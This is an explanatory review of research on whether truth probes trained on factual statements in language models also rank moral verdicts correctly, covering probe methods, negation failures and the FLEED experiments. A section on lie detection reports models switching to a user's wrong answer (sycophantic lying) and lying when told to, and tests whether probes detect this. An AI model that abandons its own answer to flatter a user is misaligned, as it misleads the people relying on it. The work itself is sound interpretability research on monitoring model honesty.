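# Do truth probes trained on factual statements work on moral statements in language models?

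## What is a truth probe, and what would it mean for one to work on moral statements?

A truth probe is a small classifier that predicts whether a statement is true, using only part of a language model's internal activity as the model processes the statement. Researchers usually train these probes on plain facts, such as that Paris is in France. Some have since asked whether a probe trained on facts also works on moral statements. A probe that does would, for example, score "This is wrong" as true and "This is not wrong" as false after a description of a theft. That result would suggest that the model may represent moral judgments in much the same way as facts. How much a positive or negative result shows depends on how the probe works and what the moral labels record.

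### Hidden states and directions

A language model predicts the next piece of a text. For example, given "New Orleans is in", a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*). The model cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a small neural network processes each token's list separately. A token's list after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer, which many papers call the residual stream activation. The model computes its prediction from the last token's list after the last layer, so any relevant information about "New Orleans" has to reach that list.

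Each hidden state in Llama 3.1 8B, the main model in the *Persona Perspectives* experiments (Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee, 2026), is a list of 4,096 numbers. A hidden state can be pictured as a point in a space with one axis per number, and a direction as an arrow in that space. If the points for true statements tend to lie further along some arrow than the points for false ones, that arrow is a truth direction. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) reported such directions in the LLaMA-2 models.

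In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) use a one-layer toy model to show one way a system trained only to predict text could develop a truth direction. In their training data, true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near other false ones, so a model that distinguishes the two kinds of text predicts the next words better. The toy model memorised individual facts within a few steps, but learned to separate true from false along a line only after much longer training. Sensible moral verdicts might also cluster in ordinary text, and the same pressure could then act on them, but the toy model dealt only with factual associations.

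### Fitting a probe

A linear probe turns a hidden state into a single score:

score = w · h + b

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant called the bias. The dot means multiplying each number in h by its weight and adding up the products. The probe classifies the statement as true if the score exceeds a threshold. Since w has the same length as h, it defines a direction in the same space, and the score measures how far h lies along that direction. Training the probe sets w and b and leaves the language model unchanged.

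Researchers usually choose w in one of two ways. Logistic regression converts the score into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), and adjusts w and b to make the correct labels of the training statements as probable as possible. The difference-of-means method computes w directly as μ⁺ − μ⁻, where μ⁺ is the average hidden state of the true statements and μ⁻ is the average hidden state of the false ones, so w points from the false average to the true average.

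The directions found by logistic regression and difference of means can differ. Marks and Tegmark describe a case in which some other property of the sentences varies along a direction that partly overlaps with truth. Logistic regression tilts its direction, w, to cancel the interference, which helps on the training data but means that w no longer points along the truth direction. In Marks and Tegmark's tests on the larger models, difference-of-means probes classified about as well as the others, and in seven of eight conditions their directions had the strongest effect on the model's answers when added to or subtracted from its hidden states. The tilt could matter especially for moral tests, because the interference the probe learned to cancel in sentences about cities may be absent from sentences about theft.

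Neither method guarantees that the direction represents truth. Marks and Tegmark used only simple, uncontroversial statements, and they acknowledge that they cannot distinguish "true" from "commonly believed" or "verifiable" with such statements. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, interpret a hidden state's position along such a direction as a degree of belief, but they also acknowledge that it is hard to separate a model's own "beliefs" from commonly held ones. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) lists coherence and likelihood as other properties a truth probe might be tracking.

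### The direction can transfer when the threshold does not

Transfer is how well a probe trained on one set of statements works, unchanged, on another set. Suppose a probe gives true factual statements scores of 3 and 4, and false ones 0 and 1. A threshold of 2 separates them perfectly. The same probe then gives two fitting moral verdicts scores of 7 and 8, and two unfitting ones 5 and 6. All four scores are above 2, so the probe classifies every verdict as true and is right half the time, the same as chance. But both fitting verdicts score higher than both unfitting ones, so a threshold of 6.5 would separate them perfectly.

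A measure called AUROC detects this. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 1.0 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than chance. In the example, the fitting verdicts score 7 and 8 and the unfitting ones score 5 and 6, so the fitting verdict scores higher in all four possible pairs. The AUROC is therefore 1.0 while accuracy at the old threshold is 50%, which means the direction has transferred but the threshold has not.

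Such shifts are unsurprising because moral sentences differ from factual ones in topic, wording and often format, and these differences can push all their hidden states the same way. If c is the common push, the new score is w · (h + c) + b, which equals the old score plus w · c. That extra term is the same for every statement, so it changes the best threshold but not the ranking. AUROC is therefore the better measure of whether two kinds of judgment share a direction. Using the probe as a monitor still requires finding the 6.5 threshold, which takes some labelled moral examples, or at least a good guess at how many of the verdicts fit.

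*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* applied a truth probe trained on plain text to held-out factual statements presented as chat. The AUROC was 0.92 in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 in Qwen 3 8B, compared with about 0.98 for a probe trained on the chat format. The plain-text probe still generally ranked true statements above false ones, but AUROC doesn't show whether its original threshold still separated them.

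An AUROC near 0.5 means the probe's scores don't usefully rank the two classes, while one well below 0.5 means the probe separates them but puts them in the wrong order. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) told a model to pretend to be dishonest. Since the user now expected falsehoods, they labelled true statements as lies and false ones as honest. A probe trained on those labels reached an AUROC of only about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements. Reversing the sign of every weight would turn 0.28 into 0.72, so the probe had probably partly learned literal truth, but with the opposite sign. Herrmann and Levinstein would not count a flipped direction as a shared one, because they say a model that stores truth along the same line for two subjects but with opposite signs is using two different codes.

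### What a moral label can record

The term "moral probe" covers classifiers trained on labels for whether an action is acceptable, whether a verdict on the action is fitting, or whether a general moral claim is true. These labels can differ even when they concern the same action. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a benchmark of everyday scenarios with human labels. In ETHICS, "I broke into a building" counts as wrong, even though a firefighter might have to do it to save someone.

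| Text | What the label records | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "I broke into a building." | Is the action acceptable? | No |
| "I broke into a building." "This is wrong." | Does the verdict fit? | Yes |
| "I broke into a building." "This is not wrong." | Does the verdict fit? | No |
| "Breaking into a building is always wrong." | Is the general claim true? | No, because of the firefighter |

The action is bad, the first verdict on it is right, and the general claim is false. A probe trained on one of these labels could easily fail on another even if the model represents all three correctly.

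Moral labels on actions are the furthest from truth labels. Kozlowski and colleagues train a truth probe and a morality probe side by side, and their morality data consist of matched first-person actions, such as calling in sick when ill and calling in sick as a lie. "I lied to my supervisor" may accurately report what somebody did, so a truth direction need not score it low. If a truth probe fails to separate moral from immoral actions in such sentences, that is therefore only weak evidence against a shared direction for factual and moral truth. If it succeeds, it may have found a distinction closer to good versus bad than to true versus false.

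Labels on verdicts are a closer match, because a verdict can be right or wrong. Ying and colleagues use them for the ethical part of FLEED, their dataset of five kinds of true and false statement. The model reads a short scenario from ETHICS, followed by "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong". Verdict labels also have a technical advantage when a test set has as many bad actions as acceptable ones and pairs each of them with both verdicts. "This is wrong" fits a bad action and "This is not wrong" fits an acceptable one, so the label depends on whether the verdict fits the action. A linear probe that only added a signal for "bad action" to a signal for "the verdict is 'wrong'" would get an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on such a set. To do better, it needs a hidden state in which the model has already compared the action with the verdict.

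General moral claims look most like factual statements. For example, "Lying to your employer is wrong" has much the same grammar as "Copper is a metal". But general moral claims are hard to label as true or false, because many have exceptions and adding "always" or "usually" can change the label.

Some work uses "moral" to describe probes that detect whether a text is about morality. The probes in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) separate sentences about care, fairness or loyalty from neutral sentences, so a cruel act and a kind one can both count as positive examples. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) points to a further difficulty. A prompt such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" has moral content, calls for a judgment of somebody's conduct, and contains the word "morally".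 An internal signal that responds to the prompt could be responding to any of these. Judgments of rudeness or imprudence are useful controls because they also concern somebody's conduct but are not moral.

Moral labels also depend on who gave them. The annotators for ETHICS were English speakers from the United States, Canada and Great Britain, and Hendrycks and colleagues discarded scenarios with low agreement, so the labels record what those people widely accept. Factual training sets limited to uncontroversial statements also favor widely accepted claims. A probe could therefore carry over from facts to morals by tracking whether most people would agree with a statement. The transfer would be real, but the probe would have found a direction for consensus, and testing on clear-cut examples alone cannot rule this out.

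### Why run the test, and how it can come out

People run the test because it bears on whether a model's values behave like beliefs. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that probing suits belief-like states and does not obviously extend to goals. If a model stores "theft is wrong" the way it stores "Paris is in France", methods for reading its factual beliefs might also read part of its values, but they could miss moral judgments stored some other way. Either way, the result concerns the model's moral judgments rather than its goals, since a model could judge theft wrong without having a goal of preventing it.

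In the simplest case, a single direction separates true from false factual statements and fitting from unfitting moral verdicts. This is close to what Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity, one of their four conditions for treating an internal representation as a belief, which requires the same representation to work across subjects. At the other extreme, the model would have separate directions for facts and morals, nearly at right angles, and a factual probe would rank moral verdicts at chance. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) cites earlier work that gives some support to this second picture for truth in general, in which probes transferred between similar tasks but failed between very different ones. Herrmann and Levinstein expect real models to fall somewhere in between.

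Partial overlap is the hardest outcome to interpret, because a probe can blend several directions. Suppose each hidden state has a general part and a factual part. The general part is +1 for true facts and fitting moral verdicts, and −1 for false facts and unfitting verdicts. The factual part is +1 for true facts and −1 for false ones, but on moral verdicts it is +3 or −3 at random. A difference-of-means probe trained on facts will weight the two parts equally, since they separate true facts from false ones equally well. On the verdicts, it gives fitting ones a score of 4 or −2 and unfitting ones 2 or −4, for an AUROC of 0.75. A probe that used only the general part would have an AUROC of 1.0 on both kinds of statement. So a perfect shared direction can exist even when a probe trained on facts transfers only moderately well.

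Ying and colleagues argue that, in general, poor transfer may mean only that training on one kind of statement did not isolate the shared direction, and good transfer does not rule out other directions that work for only one kind. They propose that broad and narrow truth directions coexist in the same model. To distinguish this from the simpler outcomes, researchers have to train on several kinds of statement together, or remove one direction and see what the remaining activity can still predict. Even then, a probe shows only that the information can be read from the hidden states. Steering experiments test whether the model uses it by adding a direction to the hidden states during a run and checking whether the answers change.

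## How well do truth probes transfer between different kinds of factual statement?

A truth probe trained on number comparisons can work almost perfectly on statements about Spanish vocabulary, but one trained on the locations of cities can fail when those statements include the word "not". The experiments that found this used no moral statements, so they don't test transfer from facts to morals. They show how much accuracy a probe can lose on unfamiliar kinds of factual statement, and results on moral statements are hard to interpret without that baseline.

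### Early successes and the trouble with "not"

Marks and Tegmark built several datasets of short statements, each on a single subject. One has about 1,500 statements placing cities in countries, another has 354 about the meaning of Spanish words, and two more have about 2,000 each on which of two numbers is larger or smaller. In an early version of their paper, they trained probes on one subject and tested them on another, using hidden states from layer 13 of LLaMA-13B. Probes trained only on number comparisons classified the Spanish statements with at least 92% accuracy with every training method they tried. Numbers and Spanish words have little in common, so these probes probably detect something fairly general.

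But probes trained on statements about cities did poorly on the same statements with "not" added, and probes trained on "larger than" statements did poorly on "smaller than" statements. The direction from false to true for the city statements was roughly at right angles to the one for their negations, while the directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" were nearly opposite.

Marks and Tegmark considered three explanations for why a probe trained on one kind of factual statement can fail on another. The model might have no truth direction, only directions for narrower properties, such as how closely a city and a country are associated. It might have a separate truth direction for each type of statement. Or it might have a general truth direction alongside other directions that happen to correlate positively with truth in one dataset and negatively in another. Their results fit the last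 explanation best, because probes transferred better after training on statements together with their opposites, which breaks the accidental correlation. The same three explanations could apply when a factual probe fails on moral statements.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, had already found a similar failure with a different kind of probe, a small neural network designed by Azaria and Mitchell. They trained it on hidden states from LLaMA 30B for statements on six subjects, then tested it on a seventh, general science. Using hidden states from the model's last layer, the probe was 83% accurate on plain science statements but 41% accurate on negated ones such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". When they added the plain science statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated science statements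 rose only to 53%.

A score of 41% is worse than guessing. A probe could score this low if it partly tracked whether the things named in a sentence are associated with each other. Adding "not" reverses the correct answer, but the earth and its orbit remain just as closely associated.

Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that more training data would fully solve the problem. Researchers can only train on statements they can label with confidence, and many other properties coincide with truth in such a set. Their examples include being commonly believed and being both true and socially acceptable to assert. The second could also describe widely shared moral verdicts. They consider some statements too debatable or ambiguous to label, including "We are morally responsible for our choices."

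### Two directions instead of one

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the negation failure with two directions. In their model, the hidden state of a statement is approximately

h ≈ μ + τg + τpq

Here μ is the average hidden state for the dataset, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector g is a general truth direction that works the same way for affirmative and negated statements. The vector q is a second direction that also separates true from false, but with the opposite sign for negated statements.

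For affirmative statements, true ones sit at μ + g + q and false ones at μ − g − q. A difference-of-means probe trained on them therefore has weights w = 2(g + q). For negated statements, the step from false to true is 2(g − q). The probe's average score for true negated statements exceeds its average for false ones by

w · 2(g − q) = 4(|g|² − |q|²)

The result depends only on whether g or q is longer. If g is longer, the probe transfers to negated statements. If they are equally long, the probe does no better than chance on negated statements, and the affirmative and negated directions are at right angles, as Marks and Tegmark saw with statements about cities. If q is longer, the probe ranks negated statements in the wrong order. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels q and leaves w = 2g, which is why adding opposites to the training data helps.

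Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that the balance between the two vectors shifts across the layers of Llama 3.1 8B, with q dominating in the early layers and g in the later ones. They therefore regard the two-dimensional structure as a stage the model passes through while processing a sentence. The number of dimensions may also not always be two. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, studies small language models and treats the number as dependent on what the model knows.

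Transfer also varies by model. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on negated versions. The probes transferred on none of the topics in Llama 2 7B, four in Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B, five in Llama 3.1 70B, and all six in the post-trained version of Llama 3.1 70B. They conclude that only more capable models have a consistent truth direction, and that the earlier failures came from the models more than from the probes. But they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so a probe could pass while performing barely better than chance.

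*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, a 2026 study of medical questions, found that negation still damaged transfer, as did a change of corpus. A change of register, such as from technical to everyday language, mostly did not.

This matters for moral tests because some of FLEED's verdicts contain a "not". A probe trained without negated sentences could fail on those verdicts because of the negation alone, regardless of how the model processes moral judgments.

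### What the words alone can predict

A probe can also score well because the wording of a statement gives away its label, and its score is then weak evidence about what the model computes. Garg (2026) measured this in *How High Is 0.6?* by training simple classifiers on the letters and words of the statements in Marks and Tegmark's datasets, without using a language model. A probe's score is evidence of anything beyond wording only if it exceeds the accuracy of these classifiers.

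The floor was near chance within most of the datasets, but it was 0.99 and 0.97 on the two number datasets. A classifier can reach these scores by giving each number a positive weight when it comes first in the sentence and a negative weight when it comes last. A probe that scores 0.99 on held-out number comparisons may therefore have learned only this weighting.

Transfer between datasets is a harder test for wording, since cues learned in one dataset often don't exist in the next. Garg compared the floors with the accuracies that Marks and Tegmark later published for difference-of-means probes:

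| Trained on | Tested on | Wording only | Probe, Llama 2 13B | Probe, Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger than, smaller than | Spanish words | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities, plain and negated | Spanish words, negated | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities, plain | Cities, negated | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| Larger than | Smaller than | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

In the first row, the probe's score of 0.97 covers 94% of the distance from the floor (0.49) to a perfect score. Wording clearly cannot explain the transfer in either row.

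In the last row, by contrast, a wording classifier trained on "larger than" gets every "smaller than" statement wrong, because the same weights now give the reverse of the correct answer. The probe on the 13B model scores 0.07, almost the same, so it may have learned little beyond the wording cue. The third row complicates the trend Bao and colleagues found, since the probe transferred to negated cities in the 13B model but not in the 70B one.

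The same check applies to moral statements. Words such as "stole" and "lied" are likely to be more common in descriptions of bad actions, so a probe trained and tested on moral descriptions could score well from vocabulary alone. A probe trained on facts about cities can't have learned those words as cues, so factual-to-moral transfer is the cleaner test. Its score still needs to be compared with a baseline, because words that appear in both kinds of statement, such as "not", can raise or lower it.

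A low floor rules out wording as the explanation for a probe's success, but not other explanations, such as how plausible a sentence sounds. Marks and Tegmark tested plausibility by training probes to separate likely text from unlikely text. These probes did better than chance on some true/false datasets but were generally poor, especially on negated statements, where the more likely sentence is often false.

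### The dispute over transfer between tasks

Researchers disagree more about how well probes transfer between less similar tasks, such as from trivia to mathematics or from questions to summaries. Some of the disagreement arises because in some experiments the probe predicts whether a statement or answer given to the model is true, while in others it predicts whether the model's own answer to a question is correct. Poulis and colleagues treat these as separate problems. The verdicts in FLEED are statements given to the model, so the first kind of experiment is more comparable to moral tests.

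Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) made the strongest case for broad transfer in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. They first trained probes on Llama 2 7B Chat using only TruthfulQA, a set of questions for measuring truthfulness. A logistic regression probe reached 82% accuracy on that dataset but averaged 54% on eight others. They then trained on 41 datasets covering 14 tasks and tested on the same eight, which belong to three tasks absent from the training data: answering short questions, summarising, and completing a passage. Average accuracy rose to 69% for logistic regression and 70% for difference of means. The variety of datasets mattered much more than the number of examples, since ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800.

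That is well above chance, but it isn't quite evidence for one direction at one layer, because Liu and colleagues selected the most useful attention heads (the parallel units that make up each layer's attention mechanism) from across the model and concatenated their outputs as the probe's input. Probes on ordinary hidden states did at least three percentage points worse.

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They had Qwen 2.5 7B answer questions from seven datasets and trained a probe on each to predict whether the model's answers were correct. Probes transferred among three datasets of general knowledge questions but mostly failed to transfer between those and datasets on biology or mathematics. Training on six datasets and testing on the seventh did not fix the problem.

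"Orthogonal" in the paper's title is a strong word for what it measured. The paper calls two directions near-orthogonal when their cosine similarity is below 0.5, which covers any angle wider than 60 degrees. The model's hidden states have 3,584 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that large would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so 0.4 would be a good deal of overlap. Plain cosine similarity also ignores that hidden states vary much more along some directions than others, which Mahalanobis similarity takes into account. The paper also used logistic regression, which finds a direction that depends on the training data, so two tasks with the same underlying truth direction could still produce different probes. Cosine similarity did predict transfer in the paper's data, but it accounted for only about a third of the variation.

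The two sets of results are more similar than the titles suggest. When Liu and colleagues added training examples from the test datasets, logistic regression averaged 79% accuracy, ten points higher than on unseen tasks. Both groups therefore found that probes performed substantially worse on new tasks. Liu and colleagues emphasise that the probe still beat chance, while Azizian and colleagues emphasise how far it fell short of a probe trained for the task. Both results would be consistent with the view of Ying and colleagues that general and narrow truth directions coexist.

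Azizian and colleagues trained a single probe on all seven datasets, and it did only slightly worse than seven separate probes. Adding together the weights of the seven separate probes worked about as well. One probe can apparently serve several tasks by blending a different direction for each. A probe trained on both factual and moral statements could succeed in the same way, so its success would not show that the two share a direction.

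Bao and colleagues found better transfer to questions than Azizian and colleagues did. They trained probes on simple statements in Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on TriviaQA and on MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects. The probes beat chance on both, and on MMLU they generally ranked answers better than probes trained on MMLU itself. On TriviaQA, keeping only the 80% of the model's answers that the probe accepted raised the share of correct answers from 55% to 64%.

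More recent work suggests that some failures come from how researchers label the training data. When a model answers freely, its correct answers may differ from its wrong ones in length or phrasing, and a probe can learn that difference instead of correctness. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026) added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to predict whether the word fitted. They used each word equally often with correct and wrong answers, so neither the answer's style nor the added word predicts the label by itself, as with balanced moral verdicts.

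Bhandari and colleagues trained probes on TriviaQA in three models with two to three billion parameters, then tested them on two other question sets. Their non-linear probes reached an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.74 on HaluEval and 0.57 to 0.68 on PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things. These probes beat conventionally labelled ones in five of six comparisons, but the two kinds of probe also read different tokens, so the labels may not explain all of the improvement. The linear probes usually did worse, and in one model, two of the three types did not reliably beat chance on PopQA. A linear probe on a small model can therefore have an AUROC close to 0.6 even when it is trained and tested on short factual questions from different sets.

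### Harder statements and different instructions

Poulis and colleagues kept the subject matter nearly constant and varied how much work it takes to determine whether a statement is true. Their simplest statements place one city in one country. Others add a negation, join two facts, or make a claim about a count, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. They also used equations with one, two or three operations. They supplied all of these statements to the models, and most of the reported results come from Llama 3.1 8B.

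At layer 25, a probe trained on single-city statements transferred well to negated and joined statements but much less well to statements that involve counting. Training on a slightly harder task did not solve this. A probe trained on counts over two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on counts over five. A probe trained directly on the five-city statements reached 0.82, so the layer contained information about their truth that the transferred probe mostly missed.

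Probes transferred poorly to three-operation equations for a different reason. Even a probe trained on such equations reached only 0.59 when the prompt asked the model whether the equation was correct, so there was little for any linear probe to find. Both cases produce a poor transfer score, so to tell them apart on moral statements, researchers need to train a second probe on the moral statements themselves. Harder statements were also longer in these experiments, so length may explain part of the decline.

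A probe trained on one-operation equations such as "37 + 15 = 52" reached an average AUROC of 0.96 on the three simplest kinds of city statement. It transferred better to geography than to harder arithmetic. Comparing an action with a moral verdict also takes more than one step, so a probe trained on single facts might fail on moral statements for that reason alone.

Instructions also affect how well probes transfer. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the directions learned in the two formats were almost at right angles, and some probes trained on bare statements lost much of their accuracy when the question was added. Changing the wording of the instruction mattered less, and the resulting directions were closely aligned. The question also improved some transfers. For example, probes trained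 on two-operation equations transferred weakly to simple city statements without an instruction but averaged 0.96 with one. An experiment that trains a probe on bare facts and then asks the model whether an action is acceptable therefore changes both the format and the subject, and either could explain a low score.

### When a moral failure is informative

Given these results, a probe's failure on moral statements is weak evidence about morality in particular if the same probe also fails on unfamiliar factual tasks. Suppose a probe trained on statements about cities has an AUROC of 0.6 on moral verdicts. If it also scores about 0.6 on counting or obscure trivia, the moral result looks like the usual drop on new material. If it scores 0.95 on several unfamiliar factual tasks, in the same model and at the same layer, the low moral score is much more likely to have something to do with morality.

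The best factual comparison would copy the format of the moral test. For example, it could add FLEED's two verdicts to a factual claim, giving "Copper is a gas. This is wrong." and "Copper is a gas. This is not wrong." These contain the same negation and involve a similar comparison between two sentences, without requiring a moral judgment. If a probe ranked them correctly but still failed on the moral verdicts, that would be good evidence that its direction does not extend to moral statements.

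## Does a probe trained on facts sort moral statements correctly, and the reverse?

In the most direct test so far, truth probes worked in both directions. Ying and colleagues trained probes on four kinds of non-moral statement and on moral verdicts, tested each probe on the other kinds, and report that all of them transferred well. But they give no separate score for the moral tests, and the format of the verdicts leaves it unclear what the probes detect. A second experiment tested transfer between facts and morals in predicting when a model's own answers would be wrong. Transfer was much weaker, with an average AUROC of 0.63 from general knowledge to morality and 0.60 in the other direction.

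### The FLEED statements

FLEED stands for fictional, logical, empirical, ethical and definitional. For each of the four non-ethical types, Ying and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Pro write 300 to 600 true claims and then make them false in ways such as adding "not", changing a quantity or substituting wrong information. "Paris is the capital of France" became "Berlin is the capital of France", and "Peter Pan can fly" became "Peter Pan cannot fly". After they removed poor or ambiguous examples by hand, each type had about 1,200 statements, half of them true.

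The ethical statements came from a different source, the part of the ETHICS dataset that covers everyday moral judgments. They are 4,000 scenarios, each under 100 characters.

The model reads each statement as an assistant's reply in a chat. For the non-ethical types, the user writes "Please tell me a fact." and the assistant replies with the true or false claim. For the ethical type, the user describes an action without asking anything, and the assistant replies "This is wrong." or "This is not wrong." The researchers write both sides of the chat, so the model only processes the text.

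The probe's input is the average of the hidden states over the assistant's reply. On moral items, this average excludes the hidden states of the words that describe the action, so it contains only the information about the action that attention has carried into the reply. The reply's first two words, "This is", come before the verdict, so their hidden states cannot show whether the verdict fits. Including them in the average probably weakens the signal a little.

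### The result

The main model was the post-trained Llama 3.3 70B. Ying and colleagues compared several layers, three kinds of linear probe and three ways of combining tokens. They chose logistic regression at layer 33 of 80, with the hidden states averaged over the reply.

Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on new examples of the kind it was trained on. Layer 33 therefore contains nearly all the information a linear probe needs to tell fitting moral verdicts from unfitting ones, so if a factual probe had failed on these verdicts, its direction would have been the cause.

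A probe trained on any of the five types of statement, including ethical ones, ranked statements of the other four types well, and the same pattern appeared in Llama 3.1 8B. A probe trained on definitions scored 0.99 on empirical facts, one of the few individual scores given in the text. The paper shows the ethical scores only in its figures. The text describes transfer among the five types as effective in one place and perfect in another, which implies scores well above chance but doesn't give exact values. A score of 0.95 would mean that a factual probe works almost as well on moral statements as on factual ones, while 0.75 would mean that it could be missing a large part of moral judgment.

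Even without the number, the result is stronger than it may look, because the subject and the format change together. In FLEED, the user's message changes from a request for a fact to a description of someone's conduct, and the reply changes from a varied sentence to one of two fixed verdicts. Poulis and colleagues found that adding a question before simple factual statements could make the truth direction nearly perpendicular to the original one.

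Vocabulary also doesn't easily explain transfer from morals to facts. The ethical set contains only two different replies, "This is wrong." and "This is not wrong.", so a probe trained on it can't learn which words tend to appear in true claims about chemistry or geography. If the probe still ranks those claims correctly, its direction must depend on something the model computes for both moral and factual replies.

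### Where the same probes failed

Ying and colleagues also tested the FLEED probes on two kinds of lying, and the results show that good transfer was not guaranteed. The first kind is sycophantic lying, in which a model gives up its own answer to agree with the user. They asked the model science and mathematics questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions, and recorded its answers. Then they asked again, adding an invented biography in which the user claimed to be an expert and stated an answer. A reply counted as a lie if the model switched from its own answer to the user's, which happened 8.5% of the time in the 70B model. The matching honest case used the same biography and question, but the user preferred the model's original answer.

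The reply agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe that detected only agreement could not separate them. The FLEED probes barely separated them either, with an AUROC of about 0.55. A probe trained on the sycophantic examples scored above 0.95, so the hidden states did differ, but not along the directions the FLEED probes had learned.

The comparison doesn't clearly show that a moral verdict is closer to a factual claim than a sycophantic answer is, because the two tests differ in other ways. The model generated the sycophantic replies itself, while the researchers wrote the moral ones, and the exam questions are much harder than everyday moral scenarios. The model was also more likely to switch when it was less confident in its first answer.

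The failure with sycophancy may depend on the model and the labels too. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), a probe trained on sycophancy examples and tested on false factual statements had an AUROC of 0.83 in Gemma 2 2B but only 0.61 in Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The probe's training labels recorded whether the user's opinion was incorrect, which is closer to an ordinary truth label than a label for whether the model had abandoned its own answer.

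In the second kind of lying, the assistant is told to pretend to be dishonest, so a true factual statement counts as a lie. A probe that detected only literal truth would rank these examples almost perfectly backwards, giving an AUROC near 0, while one that detected only whether the assistant did what the user asked would score near 1.0. Ying and colleagues report an AUROC of about 0.55 for probes trained on FLEED, so neither description fits. Probes trained on these inverted statements and tested on FLEED had an AUROC of about 0.28.

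This matters for the moral result because the two properties always occur together in the ordinary FLEED prompts. When the user asks for a fact, a true claim is also the reply the user wanted. When the user describes a theft, "This is wrong." is both a fitting verdict and what a helpful assistant would normally write. Ying and colleagues did not make an inverted version of the moral set, in which a user asks for bad moral advice and the unfitting verdict becomes the expected one.

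### What the word "not" does to the scores

In FLEED, "not" is common in the false factual claims and rare in the true ones, because adding it was one way to make a claim false. A probe trained on these claims could therefore learn to give lower scores to statements containing "not", and it would then do the same with the moral verdicts.

Suppose a probe gives 2 to a fitting verdict and −2 to an unfitting one, then subtracts 5 if the verdict contains "not":

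| Action | Verdict | Does it fit? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | "This is wrong." | Yes | 2 |
| Acceptable | "This is not wrong." | Yes | −3 |
| Acceptable | "This is wrong." | No | −2 |
| Bad | "This is not wrong." | No | −7 |

The fitting verdict scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75, even though the probe detects fit perfectly. With a penalty below 4, every fitting verdict would outscore every unfitting one, and the AUROC would be 1.0.

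Negation can disrupt probes more in early layers. Poulis and colleagues found that, at layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on plain statements about cities ranked the negated versions almost exactly backwards. If a factual probe did the same with moral verdicts, it would order the "wrong" verdicts correctly and the "not wrong" verdicts in reverse. The two halves would cancel out, giving an AUROC of 0.5, and the probe would seem not to transfer to morality at all. The problem disappeared in the middle layers, where Ying and colleagues took their hidden states.

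If the verdicts are balanced, the word "not" can hide transfer but cannot create it. The word "wrong" can mean either "immoral" or "incorrect", and a factual probe may give the word a low score because it often appears near false claims. In a balanced set, this also lowers measured transfer rather than raising it. Replacing the verdicts with "This is unethical." and "This is acceptable." would remove both problems, but Ying and colleagues report no test with other wordings.

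### Whether the verdicts are balanced

The last few paragraphs assume that bad actions appear equally often with each verdict, and that acceptable actions do too. Otherwise, a probe could succeed without comparing the verdict with the action.

Ying and colleagues call their datasets balanced, but they don't say whether each action appears with both verdicts or only one. With 4,000 scenarios, choosing a single verdict at random for each action would be nearly as good as showing both, but choosing it some other way might not be.

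The main text also describes the ethical category differently from the appendix. It defines ethical truths as behaviors that people generally recognize as ethical, and gives the example "I told the jury the correct information". Labels based on that definition would record whether the action is acceptable. If the researchers had used such labels and followed each action with its correct verdict, every acceptable action would end in "This is not wrong." and every bad one in "This is wrong." A probe could get perfect accuracy from the verdict's wording, and a factual probe that merely gave the word "wrong" a low score would seem to work on moral statements.

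The appendix makes this unlikely. It lists the two possible verdicts alongside the "true/false claim" used for the other types, which makes most sense if a fitting verdict counts as a true claim and an unfitting one as a false claim. One sentence explaining how the verdicts were assigned would have settled the question, and the whole moral result depends on the answer.

### What the probes could be detecting instead of moral truth

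Balanced verdicts rule out only some shortcuts. Any explanation also has to work for the factual statements, because a probe trained on them can only learn properties that differ between the true and false ones.

| What the probe might detect | AUROC on balanced verdicts | Differs between FLEED's true and false facts? |
|---|---|---|
| How pleasant the action is | 0.5 | No |
| Whether the reply contains "not" | 0.5 | Yes |
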